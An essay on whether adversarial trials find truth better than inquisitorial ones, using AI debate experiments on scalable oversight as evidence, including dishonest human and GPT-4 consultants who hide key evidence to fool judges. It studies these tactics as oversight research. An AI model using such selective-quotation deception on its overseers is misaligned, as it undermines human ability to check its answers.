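# What AI debate experiments suggest about adversarial legal procedure

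## The dispute over adversarial trials and why court records cannot settle it

In adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral fact-finder, either a court judge or a jury, decides between them. It is the usual form of trial in the United States, England and other common-law countries. In inquisitorial procedure, the usual form in continental Europe, a court judge or other neutral official runs the investigation and the questioning. Lawyers have argued for generations about which finds the truth more often. The argument has lasted partly because courts almost never learn whether a verdict was right.

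Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The police say the light was red, and the driver says it was green. Under adversarial procedure, the prosecutor finds and calls witnesses who saw red. The driver's lawyer finds and calls witnesses who saw green, and cross-examines the prosecutor's witnesses about the sun in their eyes and how far away they stood. The court judge keeps order and the jury decides. If a bus driver also saw red, the defense has no reason to call her, and if the prosecutor never found her, the jury will not learn that she exists. Under inquisitorial procedure, an official opens a file, interviews witnesses for both versions, perhaps orders a report on the timing of the signal, and asks most of the questions at the hearing. The lawyers can propose witnesses but do not control the file, so whether the court hears from the bus driver depends on how thorough the official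 was.

Few countries have a purely adversarial or purely inquisitorial system. In France, the standard example of an inquisitorial system, examining judges investigate only a small minority of cases, mostly serious or complicated crimes, and the police investigate the rest under prosecutors' supervision. In New York, a person who contests a minor traffic ticket may face an adjudicator who questions the witnesses and then rules. *Adversarial Inquisitions* (Findley, 2012) also cites work by Amalia Kessler, who argues that English and American courts of equity used a largely inquisitorial procedure as late as the nineteenth century.

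Defenders of partisan advocacy argue that the desire to win gives each side a reason to show the fact-finder what the other would rather omit. The prosecutor searches for whatever hurts the defendant and the defense lawyer for whatever helps, and this can work even if neither cares about the truth. Some defenders, including the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, add that a lone investigator tends to settle on an answer too early. Supporters of inquisitorial procedure reply that an official trying to find the truth should reach it more reliably than two people trying to win.

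### The critics' case

In one of the sharpest attacks on adversarial trials, *The Search for Truth*, Frankel (1975) drew on nine years as a sitting federal trial judge in New York to argue that American lawyers and courts rank truth too low. When two parties contradict each other about whether a light was red, one of them is wrong, so in a large share of trials at least one skilled lawyer is working against the facts. Frankel described lawyers who ask questions that make an honest witness look unreliable, or stop just before an awkward answer would come out. They also look for experts who will agree with them and avoid learning too much from their own clients. The court waits for the parties to present evidence and seldom knows what they have withheld.

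Frankel conceded that the same techniques expose liars, but he complained that they work on truthful witnesses too. He noted the standard reply, which he took from the legal scholar Monroe Freedman, that the system expects an equally single-minded advocate on the other side and an impartial judge above both. That reply assumes the opponent can undo the damage, a factual claim that Frankel thought the profession had never tested. He observed that historians and doctors also need facts but do not copy the courtroom. He had little faith in court judges asking their own questions, because a judge without an investigator's file may expose one side's secret and never suspect the other's. Frankel later insisted that he had wanted to reform the adversary system and had never proposed abolishing it.

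Frankel acknowledged that his lecture largely followed Judge Jerome Frank's *Courts on Trial* (1949). Findley cites the same book first among his sources for the charge that litigants coach witnesses, suppress facts and distort the truth.

Findley, who helped run a project to free wrongly convicted prisoners in Wisconsin, starts from a different weakness, which is that adversarial testing assumes two roughly equal sides and American criminal courts seldom have them. The state controls the crime scene, the police and nearly all the forensic laboratories. Many poor defendants get a lawyer with little time or money to investigate anything. Findley cites a 1987 study of New York City in which court-appointed defense lawyers investigated 27 percent of homicide cases and 12 percent of other felonies. Each side can also keep much of its evidence secret until trial, which rewards what Findley calls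 "trial by ambush," where an opponent first hears a witness in the courtroom and has little chance to check the story.

Some experimental evidence supports him on coaching. In one study he cites, witnesses interviewed by a simulated lawyer gave testimony that leaned toward that lawyer's side. In another, warning witnesses about hostile cross-examination made them more confident, especially when they were mistaken.

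The two complaints call for different remedies. If Findley is right, more money and early disclosure would fix much of the problem. He proposes keeping opposing advocates but having them share control of the investigation. If Frankel is right, two well-funded and evenly matched lawyers could still leave a jury worse informed than it should be. Courtroom experience does not show which of them is right. Frankel admitted in a footnote that his factual claims were neither quantified nor tightly documented, and that they came from introspection, observation, reading and conversations with other judges. Defenders of the system have mostly argued from the same kind of evidence.

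### What court records leave out

Court records cannot show which procedure makes fewer mistakes, because usually nobody knows the right answer, even after the verdict. The legal scholar Stillwell (2025), in *Placebo Trials*, repeats another researcher's conclusion that the overall error rate of American criminal justice is "unknown, and unknowable". The estimates she quotes for the number of wrongly convicted people now in prison range from 46,000 to 230,000.

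Exonerations are cases in which a court or official has admitted the mistake, but they are an unrepresentative sample of court errors. When Stillwell wrote, the National Registry of Exonerations had recorded 3,582 of them in the United States since 1989. Fewer than a fifth of violent crimes involve biological evidence that a laboratory could test, and in most older cases nobody collected it properly or kept it. Findley counted at least 278 people whom DNA testing alone had cleared by late 2011. Almost all had been convicted of rape or murder, so we can learn little from their cases about errors in fraud or contract disputes. The registry also leaves out guilty people who went free. A country with few exonerations may make few mistakes, or may have few people looking for them.

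It is also hard to isolate the effect of procedure by comparing countries, because no government assigns cases to procedures at random. France and the United States differ in their police, crimes, penalties and lawyers, and any of these could produce a difference in error rates. The cases that reach trial also differ. In France, weak cases tend to drop out during the judicial investigation, while many strong ones go to trial. In the United States, a defendant facing strong evidence will often plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence. Most American criminal cases end in a plea and most civil ones in a settlement, and Frankel thought the system was tolerable only because most people entitled to a trial never had one. The remaining trials are unrepresentative, with a disproportionate share of disputes whose value the parties could not agree on.

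It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a mistake. Suppose the driver did run the red light but the prosecutor could not prove it. An acquittal would then be correct under the rules of criminal law but factually wrong. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer 2007) calls the first standard procedural and the second "omniscient". The dispute about truth-finding is mostly about the omniscient standard, but court records can be used to assess verdicts only by the procedural one, if at all.

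### An estimate from judges and juries

Spencer tried to estimate the accuracy of verdicts without knowing the correct ones, by comparing the jury's verdict with the verdict the court judge would have given. His method relies on an idea familiar from survey statistics, that two independent measurements of the same thing carry information about how accurate each one is.

The data came from a study of felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., in 2000 and 2001, described in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005). Court staff gave each judge a questionnaire once the jury had retired. Before hearing the verdict, the judge wrote down how he or she would have decided the case alone. In the 290 trials that Spencer used, all of which ended in a jury verdict, judge and jury agreed 77 percent of the time. Much of this agreement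 could have arisen by chance, because both convicted often. Two fact-finders who convicted at the same rates without regard to the evidence would have agreed in 62 percent of cases. In most of the disagreements, the judge would have convicted and the jury acquitted (17.6 percent of all trials, against 5.5 percent for the reverse).

The rate of agreement gives an estimate of accuracy if judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Setting this equal to 0.77 gives *p* ≈ 0.87. (The other solution, 0.13, would mean that both are usually wrong; Spencer takes the higher one.) By this estimate, about one verdict in eight was wrong. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 89 percent for a much larger set of trials from the 1950s, which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel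 collected for *The American Jury*.

Spencer presents the 87 percent as an upper limit on the jury's accuracy. The figure is too high if judges are more accurate than juries on average, or if judges and juries tend to make the same mistakes. If the judge is ten percentage points more accurate, the jury's figure falls to 82 percent. Using a more elaborate model that included ratings of the strength of the evidence, he estimated that juries convicted 25 percent of the defendants who were truly not guilty and acquitted 14 percent of those who were guilty. Under this model, about one in ten convicted defendants was innocent. The standard errors are sizable (seven percentage points on the 25 percent), and Spencer warns against extending any of the numbers beyond these trials, because the researchers did not choose the courts or the cases at random.

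The economists Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, object that judges and juries err at different rates, and that their errors are not independent because a complicated case is hard for both. This is a fair objection to 87 percent as a best guess, but it matters less if 87 percent is treated as a ceiling, since shared errors push the true figure down. Shared errors are still the main problem for the dispute about procedure, because judge and jury watched the same trial. If a coached witness deceived both of them, or neither side called the bus driver, the case is recorded as agreement and raises the estimate, so the method cannot detect the failures that Frankel and Findley describe.

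Kanaya and Taylor's own approach needs only one decision-maker. They took court records from Virginia and used defendants' fines in later years as a clue to guilt. If people with very heavy later fines were almost certainly guilty the first time, the share of them whom the court acquitted approximates the rate of wrongful acquittal. That share was between 18 and 42 percent, depending on the offense and on the defendant's race and gender. Their figures for wrongful conviction ranged from 40 to 70 percent, but they advise readers not to put much weight on those, because the calculation needs an assumption that they cannot check. They think no reliable method yet exists for measuring how well criminal courts perform. Even with one, comparing the two procedures would require matching data from an inquisitorial country, and the comparison would still face the problem of unlike cases.

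Stillwell proposes staging trials in which the correct verdict is known in advance. In these "placebo trials", actors would present a prosecution to jurors who believe it is real, with a gap in the evidence that makes acquittal the only correct verdict. Researchers could then change one feature of the procedure at a time and measure how the acquittal rate changes. The proposal is still a thought experiment, would be expensive to run, and could detect only wrongful convictions, but its logic is sound.

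### Debate between AI systems

AI researchers arrived at the same design while working on a different problem. Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate what the systems produce, and this stops working once the output is too complicated for the raters to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a remedy called debate, in which two AI systems, each trained to win, argue before a human judge. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can answer that an expedited service exists. The judge needs to follow only the points in dispute. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is very close to what defenders of adversarial trials have long said about lawyers.

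Irving and colleagues regarded the claim as empirical. Testing it requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, so that the experimenter can score the judge's decision against the known answer, or ground truth. In their first test, the judge was a small image-recognition program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. It named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were picked at random. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of images. Without that commitment it won on 74.4 percent, so a good part of the gain came from holding the liar to one digit.

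Later experiments kept this design but used language. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people argue about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges were correct 84 percent of the time with two opposing advocates and 74 percent with one. On the theoretical side, the original proposal assumed that an honest debater could carry out an impossibly long computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions that need only a manageable one. Work on the method continues, some of it with government backing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came from a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

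An important difference between the 2018 proposal and a trial is that the proposal's debaters may choose what to argue for, and may even agree, whereas a lawyer takes the client's side. The experiments largely removed this difference. The digit test made one debater the liar from the start, and Michael and colleagues randomly assigned their debaters opposite answers, so one of them had to argue for a false answer, like a lawyer with a false case.

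AI researchers have mostly looked to law for help in understanding debate. Irving and colleagues called legal argument a useful analogy because it also involves people with expert knowledge addressing judges and juries who have none. They wrote that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. Lawyers can instead ask what the debate experiments show about adversarial procedure. An experimenter can give comparable judges the same question with and without an opponent present, and then check which answers were right.

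## One advocate or two: the basic comparison

Michael and colleagues published transcripts from their experiment at New York University in which two judges considered the same question. One judge heard both sides, and the other heard a single advocate.

The question was why Pashkov, a Soviet spy in the science fiction story "The Cool War," sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own scheme, and the incorrect one was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The advocates had the whole story, but the judge had never read it and saw only their arguments and the passages they chose to quote. Researchers call this setup "information asymmetry."

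In the debate, two advocates each defended a different answer. They wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns replying. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of direct quotation, and the software highlighted quotations so that the judge could tell the story's words from an advocate's paraphrase. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so the two advocates together could quote at most 1.8 percent of a typical story in each round. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, questioned the advocates, and decided whether to stop.

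The advocate for the wrong answer had a good quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans just before the sale that his side favors "any disturbance close to the United States." The honest advocate opened with a later scene, in which the Cubans complain after their arrest that a fat little Russian has framed them. After the opening statements, the judge favored the wrong answer, 70 percent to 30. In the third round, the honest advocate added that Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The opponent never addressed the invoice. After three rounds, the judge put 99 percent on the correct answer, noting that the honest side's evidence came later in the story and that the other side had not contested it.

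In the consultancy, another judge heard only one advocate, whom the experimenters had assigned the wrong answer. They assign a consultant the correct answer half of the time, so the judge has no initial reason to trust or distrust the consultant. A consultant gets twice the space of a debater, so the judge reads the same amount per round as in a debate. This consultant quoted the line about disturbances and kept returning to it. The judge was suspicious and asked what someone defending the other answer would cite. The consultant mentioned the arrest but stopped just before the line where the Cubans say they were framed. The judge asked for a summary, for the first and last lines of the story, and for proof of Pashkov's motives. After eleven rounds the judge gave up, 60 percent in favor of the wrong answer, and noted that the consultant might be hiding evidence. The consultant had never revealed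 where the invoice ended up.

Michael and colleagues chose this pair of transcripts because it illustrates their findings, so it should not count as extra evidence for them.

### Scoring the judge and the advocates

The judge's score at the end of a session is

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who stops at once with 50 percent on each answer scores −1, and one who ends up 99 percent sure of the wrong answer scores worse than −6.

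Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. Suppose a judge thinks one answer is 70 percent likely to be correct. Reporting 70 percent gives an expected score of −0.88 before the penalty for length. Exaggerating to 90 percent lowers it to −1.10, because the heavy loss when the judge is wrong outweighs the small gain when the judge is right. The length penalty gives the judge a reason to stop once they seem unlikely to learn much from another round. On the "Cool War" question, the debate judge scored about −0.1. The consultancy judge scored about −1.8, and would have done better by reporting 50 percent at the start and stopping there.

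Each advocate's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that advocate's answer, whether or not the answer was correct. An advocate with a false case therefore had the same reason to win as one with a true case. Advocates' scores included no length penalty, because an advocate who expected to lose might otherwise have argued badly to finish sooner. The scores determined places on a leaderboard, and participants received an hourly wage regardless of score.

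### Two experiments that found no benefit

Researchers at the same university had already tried something simpler, without success. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions from the same collection of stories. Each argument was a short paragraph with one to three quotations attached. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story, the quotations and the arguments for both answers. For comparison, they judged other questions with the story and the quotations but no arguments, or with the story alone.

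Quotations improved workers' accuracy, but adding arguments to them did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that passed both of the researchers' tests for plausibility. On these, workers were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with quotations added, and 71.7 percent with quotations and arguments. Workers leaned slightly toward whichever answer had the longer argument, although correct answers did not have longer arguments than wrong ones. In a survey afterward, nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

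Parrish and colleagues suspected the trouble was that the arguments were written independently, so neither writer had pointed out the flaws in the other's case. They tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They paid ten professional writers to attack the existing arguments. They also used more careful judges, 16 people who had done well in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment, again with the story available. Judges could abstain if unsure.

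Reading arguments and counter-arguments made no statistically significant difference to judges' accuracy. When abstaining carried only a small advantage, judges were right 74.8 percent of the time without any arguments and 72.2 percent after reading both sides. When the researchers rewarded caution more strongly, the figures were 66.7 and 64.7 percent, and judges abstained on about a fifth of the questions. Poor writing does not seem to explain the result, because reviewers rated the counter-arguments above seven out of ten on average and found that the great majority clearly answered the argument they were meant to attack.

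### The 2023 results

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who served as both advocates and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of experience in Jewish legal reasoning. Most readers got each question wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but every reader with unlimited time got it right. Between February and August 2023 the group completed 413 sessions, all with human judges. The advocates were human in some sessions and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, in others.

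| Advocates and protocol | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human advocates, adding an opponent raised accuracy by ten percentage points. If the two protocols were equally good, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be 0.04. That is fairly weak evidence on its own, and a rough 95 percent interval for the gain runs from zero to 21 points. The researchers also added consultancy only in June, so participants had more practice at judging debates, and the mix of judges changed over the months. After an adjustment for who was judging, the difference was still statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.0487).

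Debates were also 68 percent as long as consultancies, and judges saw 61 percent as much quoted text. By the end of an average debate, the judge had read 3.5 percent of the story. Accuracy could not have risen much further, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. The researchers estimated a realistic ceiling of about 92.5 percent from the advocates' ratings of the questions.

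Judges did well even with a single consultant. By asking questions and staying skeptical, they were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had believed every consultant. They did much worse when the consultant was lying, and dishonest human consultants fooled them 40 percent of the time.

Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after debates than after consultancies, but in both they were overconfident when they were most certain. Debate judges who ended at least 95 percent certain were right 88 percent of the time. This overconfidence matters for criminal trials, where the standard of proof requires something close to certainty.

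When GPT-4 was the advocate, adding an opponent made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy, probably because judges could easily tell when GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer. They were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74 percent when it defended the right one. Judges learned to ask it for a summary of the story or for its view of the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. GPT-4 was also a weak opponent, which limited what a second advocate could add. It quoted less than half as much text as human debaters did, and more than a third of what it quoted was repeated. Judges rated its engagement with the other side 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people.

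Later experiments with more capable AI advocates have mostly agreed with the 2023 human result. Khan and colleagues (2024) found an advantage for debate in a larger set of experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate and 60.0 percent after a consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, with no hidden text. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate. Among those who dealt with a consultant, it went from 51.25 to 48.75 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The 2023 result therefore looks less like a fluke than it would from its p-value alone.

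### Why the later experiment came out differently

The 2022 and 2023 experiments used the same kind of question but made different comparisons, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to contradict each other. Parrish and colleagues tested whether someone who can look at the evidence directly does better with opposing arguments than with none. Michael and colleagues tested whether a second advocate helps someone who depends on advocates for everything.

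The judge's access to the story probably mattered most. A person who can skim the text gets around 70 percent of these questions right unaided, so arguments can help less and are easy to ignore. In nine out of ten of the 2023 debates, the judge began with almost no idea which answer was right, giving each a probability between 45 and 55 percent. Both situations occur in court. A jury deciding whether a traffic light was red did not see it and relies on the parties to call witnesses who did, while a court judge interpreting a two-page contract can read it. If these results carry over, opposing advocates should help the jury more than the judge.

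The 2022 and 2023 experiments also differed in other ways. The 2022 writers produced one argument or one rebuttal and never had to defend it. The 2023 debaters had to assume that another round might follow, in which their opponent could rebut any false statement. Judges in 2023 could also ask questions, and the debaters were experienced and received regular feedback. No experiment has separated all these factors. The extra rounds alone may not explain much of the difference in results, since *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between language models. Those debates had a fixed length, though, so the last speaker knew that no reply was coming.

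### Where the judges went wrong

Defenders of adversarial trials say that an opponent will bring out whatever an advocate omits. Michael and colleagues examined every session with human advocates in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and they recorded one or more reasons for each mistake.

In 13 of the 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment (52 percent), the judge failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This was by far the most common cause of error, and an opponent is supposed to prevent it. Michael and colleagues themselves compared this to litigation, noting that a one-sided inquiry can miss evidence in the same way.

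A determined judge could sometimes do the opponent's work. In one consultancy, about a story in which convicts have their bodies altered for life on other planets, the consultant was arguing that the main benefit of the change was superhuman powers. The correct answer was a shorter prison sentence and more efficient labor. Asked to fill a gap between two quotations, the consultant supplied the beginning and end of the passage and left out the middle. The judge insisted, and the missing words turned out to be that hardly anyone wanted to undergo the change. The judge then settled on the correct answer, but only after nine rounds, and Michael and colleagues describe such successes as unusual. American evidence law gives this task to the opponent. Under the rule of completeness, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require the rest, so a prosecutor who reads out "the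 gun was mine" may have to let the jury hear that the defendant had sold it months before. The rule is most useful to a party who already knows what the rest of the statement contains. (Whether a consultant resembles anyone in an inquisitorial court is a separate matter, since an investigating official does not have an answer to defend.)

Opponents did not completely solve the problem of missing evidence. In 11 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong (46 percent), the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. The judge was then in much the same position as one facing a dishonest consultant, because nobody had shown them something decisive in the story. This happened less often in debate, however. Withheld evidence contributed to a wrong decision in about one consultancy in seven, while poor use of evidence by the honest side did so in about one debate in fourteen.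 An opponent exposes an omission only if they notice it and have the skill to explain why it matters. Findley's complaint about defense lawyers who investigate very few of their cases concerns the same weakness.

The opponent's arguments also don't help if the judge misses them or stops before hearing them all. In 38 percent of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest side had made a clear argument and the judge missed it. In a quarter of them, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either debater had replied to the other. One judge, deciding whether a character felt any emotion about a killing, found the honest opening weak, assumed that a second round would add nothing, and chose the wrong answer. A jury has to hear both sides' evidence before it votes, so the errors that came from stopping early would probably not carry over to a trial.

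Michael and colleagues expect debate to improve as advocates become more skillful, because honest debaters would waste less evidence, though they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too. They expect consultancy to get worse, because consultants would hide evidence better.

### What an opponent's silence tells the judge

An opponent's silence on a point can also help the judge. The debate judge in the "Cool War" session relied partly on the other side's failure to contest the evidence about the invoice. In the consultancy, the line about disturbances near the United States went uncontested for eleven rounds, but the judge could infer nothing from that because there was no opponent to contest it.

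Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, can express the difference. The figures here are invented. Suppose an advocate makes a claim that the judge considers as likely to be true as false, and an informed opponent says nothing in reply. This opponent convincingly rebuts 80 percent of false claims and makes 10 percent of true claims look false.

Silence follows 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, so it is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true. The judge began with even odds, so the odds are now 4.5 to 1, and the probability that the claim is true has risen from 50 to about 82 percent, although the judge has seen none of the source. A rebuttal is eight times as likely if the claim is false, and would have lowered the probability to about 11 percent.

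Without an opponent, no claim is rebutted, whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio for silence is therefore 1, and the judge's probability that the claim is true stays at 50 percent. An opponent who does not know the facts helps the judge only slightly. If such an opponent could rebut only 15 percent of false claims, and still rebutted 10 percent of true ones, the ratio would be 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and silence would raise the probability only to 51 percent.

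Limited space weakens the signal in a similar way, because a debater with 750 characters cannot answer everything. If lack of room halved both rates, so that the opponent rebutted 40 percent of false claims and 5 percent of true ones, the ratio would fall to about 1.6 and the judge should end up near 61 percent. An advocate who makes ten dubious claims at once exploits this limit, because the opponent will have to leave some unanswered. Timing also matters. The opening statements in the 2023 debates were simultaneous, so a judge who stopped after them could learn nothing from what either side had failed to answer.

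This reasoning may explain why consultants persuaded judges of the truth less often than debaters did, even though they quoted more of the story (about 402 characters per round, against 362 for two debaters combined). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges give little weight to a consultant's claim unless a quotation supports it, while a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. They did not measure how often debaters rebutted true and false claims, so the size of the effect is unknown. It was probably smaller than in the example, since judges rated even the human debaters only 2.5 out of 5 for answering each other.

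Courts have arrived at a similar rule in a different way. In *United States v. Hale* (1975), police had arrested a man for robbery, told him of his right to remain silent, and asked where he had got the $158 in his pocket. He did not answer. At trial he testified that his estranged wife had given him about $150 to buy money orders, and the prosecutor made him admit that he had never told the police this. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a new trial. It explained that failing to contest a statement counts as accepting it only when it would have been natural to object. A suspect who has just heard that anything he says can be used against him has good reason to keep quiet even if he is innocent.

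Hale, a suspect in a police station, was in a very different position from an advocate who has every reason to speak, but the calculation is the same. If innocent suspects stay silent almost as often as guilty ones, the ratio is close to 1. The justices also worried that jurors would give Hale's silence much more weight than it deserved, in effect treating a ratio near 1 as though it were 4.5.

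## The missing comparison with a neutral investigator

We can learn little about inquisitorial procedure from the ten-point advantage that Michael and colleagues found for debate, because a consultant's role is very different from an investigating judge's. In the traffic-light case, consultancy would mean tossing a coin to decide whether the jury hears only the prosecutor or only the defense lawyer. No country runs its courts like that, and even a mediocre official who tries to follow the evidence should be right more than half the time.

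The AI debate experiments have not yet included a neutral investigator. To include one, researchers could let a person read the whole story, pay that person according to whether the judge reaches the correct answer, and compare the judge's accuracy with accuracy after a debate. Until then, the comparison has to rely on lawyers' reports about neutral inquiry and on experiments in which a single advocate argues for the answer it believes is correct.

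### The case for neutral questioning

The American law professor John Langbein made the best-known modern case for putting a court judge in charge of the evidence in his 1985 article "The German Advantage in Civil Procedure." Bohlander, in *The German Advantage Revisited*, summarizes the article and checks it against his own experience as a German judge. In Langbein's account, the lawyers suggest lines of inquiry and nominate witnesses, but the judge investigates the facts and does most of the questioning. The court holds as many hearings as it needs, so a party surprised by new evidence can answer it at the next one. This would make the "trial by ambush" that Findley complained about much less effective.

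*Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States* (Kötz, 2003) draws heavily on Langbein to describe the hearing. The judge invites a witness to tell the story in her own words, then asks questions to test it and fill the gaps. The lawyers go last and usually have little left to ask. Because the witness won't face hostile cross-examination, nobody needs to rehearse her for it, and a lawyer who spent hours with her beforehand would only make the judge doubt her. If the case depends on a medical question, the court picks the expert after consulting the parties.

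Kötz had served as an expert both for German courts and for a party in London. In London he found it hard to resist joining the client's team, which meant hiding his doubts and playing up the strong points, and he could tell himself that the other side had an expert too. This is only one man's recollection, but it compares the same person in two roles, which court statistics don't do.

The debate experiments cannot test this part of Langbein's case. The debaters selected evidence from a short story, and they could not alter its text as a lawyer might alter testimony by coaching a witness. If partisan lawyers damage testimony before the fact-finder hears it, the experiments make adversarial procedure look better than it is.

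Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied to Langbein in 1988 that a judge who runs the inquiry will prejudge it. Fuller had feared the same of any lone investigator. German procedure does allow a judge's early theory to shape the inquiry. The judge works out from the written pleadings which issue is likely to decide the case and takes evidence on that issue first. If a party offers a witness on a point the judge considers irrelevant, the witness never testifies. Bohlander accepts that the judge's initial view determines which evidence the court examines first, but he thinks the alternative is to waste everyone's time. He also notes that the view can change as the evidence comes in.

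Allen and his co-authors also objected to how German courts record testimony. The judge dictates a summary instead of keeping a full transcript, and they cited a study suggesting that judges sometimes distort what a witness said or steer the witness toward a statement that fits the judge's own view. The lawyers can propose corrections and ask follow-up questions. Kötz regards those questions as a remedy for unfair questioning by the judge, but he also says that a lawyer who examines a witness at length seems to imply that the judge does not know the job, which is risky because the judge decides the case.

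No one knows how often early theories lead German courts to the wrong result. Even for criminal cases, Grunewald (2014) writes in *Comparing Injustices* that the extent of wrongful convictions in Germany is unknown.

Kötz also thinks that Langbein overstated the difference between the two countries, because German civil procedure is itself adversarial. In a German civil case, the parties and their lawyers investigate, decide which facts to allege and name the witnesses. If one side alleges something and the other does not dispute it, the judge must accept it, even if he believes it is false. Bohlander adds that a judge who investigated independently might look biased and face a motion for disqualification. In criminal cases, by contrast, the judge can look beyond a confession and call other witnesses.

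If he is right, Langbein's article is an argument about who should question the witnesses and choose the experts, and it does not support removing the opponent. A German civil hearing would then be more like the debates at New York University, where the judge questioned two opposing advocates, than like the consultancies.

### Judges who could read the source

A year after the New York study, Google DeepMind published a much larger set of experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Large language models (LLMs) filled every role. The advocates were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them.

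Kenton and colleagues compared six protocols on 128 questions from each of nine collections. In three collections, the advocates had a source text that the judge could not see. Five others had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, hard science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The ninth used questions with images. Every question had one right and one wrong answer. Advocates normally had three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn.

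| Protocol | What the judge received |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question and the two answers |
| Direct answering with the source | The question, the two answers and the full source text |
| Consultancy | One advocate's case, for the right answer in one session and the wrong answer in another |
| Debate | The cases of two advocates with opposite answers |
| Open consultancy | One advocate's case for the answer it believed correct |
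| Open debate | That advocate's case and an opponent's case for the other answer |

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of question, which extended the 2023 result well beyond short stories. When the advocates had a source the judge could not see, debate also beat direct answering, where the judge has no advocates, for every judge except the weakest. On the other questions, debate had at most a small advantage over direct answering.

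All four judge models did best when they read the source text. Even the weakest judge did better with the text than with a debate between two stronger models. Kenton and colleagues wrote that strong evidence for debate would have required it to do at least as well as reading the source, and it did not. They suspected that the judge models had an advantage in direct answering because their training had included plenty of it and probably very little judging of debates. But Parrish and colleagues found a similar result with people, who gained nothing from reading arguments about a story when they could look at the story itself.

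This result favors courts that work from a case file. If the file contains the bus driver's statement, the judge can read it even if neither lawyer mentions her. But Kenton's judges had a better file than any court will get. The source text was complete, no party had written it, and the longest texts were only a few thousand words. In one of the three collections, the source text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so reading it was close to being told the answer. Someone has to compile a court's case file, and if the police never interviewed the bus driver, the judge will not learn about her by reading it. The comparison therefore shows the value of reading evidence that has already been collected, but not whether an official would collect the right evidence.

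### When the advocate believes its case

Open consultancy is closer to an official inquiry than ordinary consultancy is, because the advocate argues for the answer it would choose itself. Kenton and colleagues constructed this condition from existing consultancies. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, with the source text if there was one, and selected the consultancies in which the advocate had defended the same answer. These advocates were therefore arguing for the model's own answer, but under instructions to persuade the judge. They resembled the investigator whom Allen and his co-authors worry about, one who forms an honest opinion and then defends it.

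The consultant chose the correct answer on 88 percent of the questions with a hidden source, 84 percent of those without one, and 71 percent of those with images. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong.

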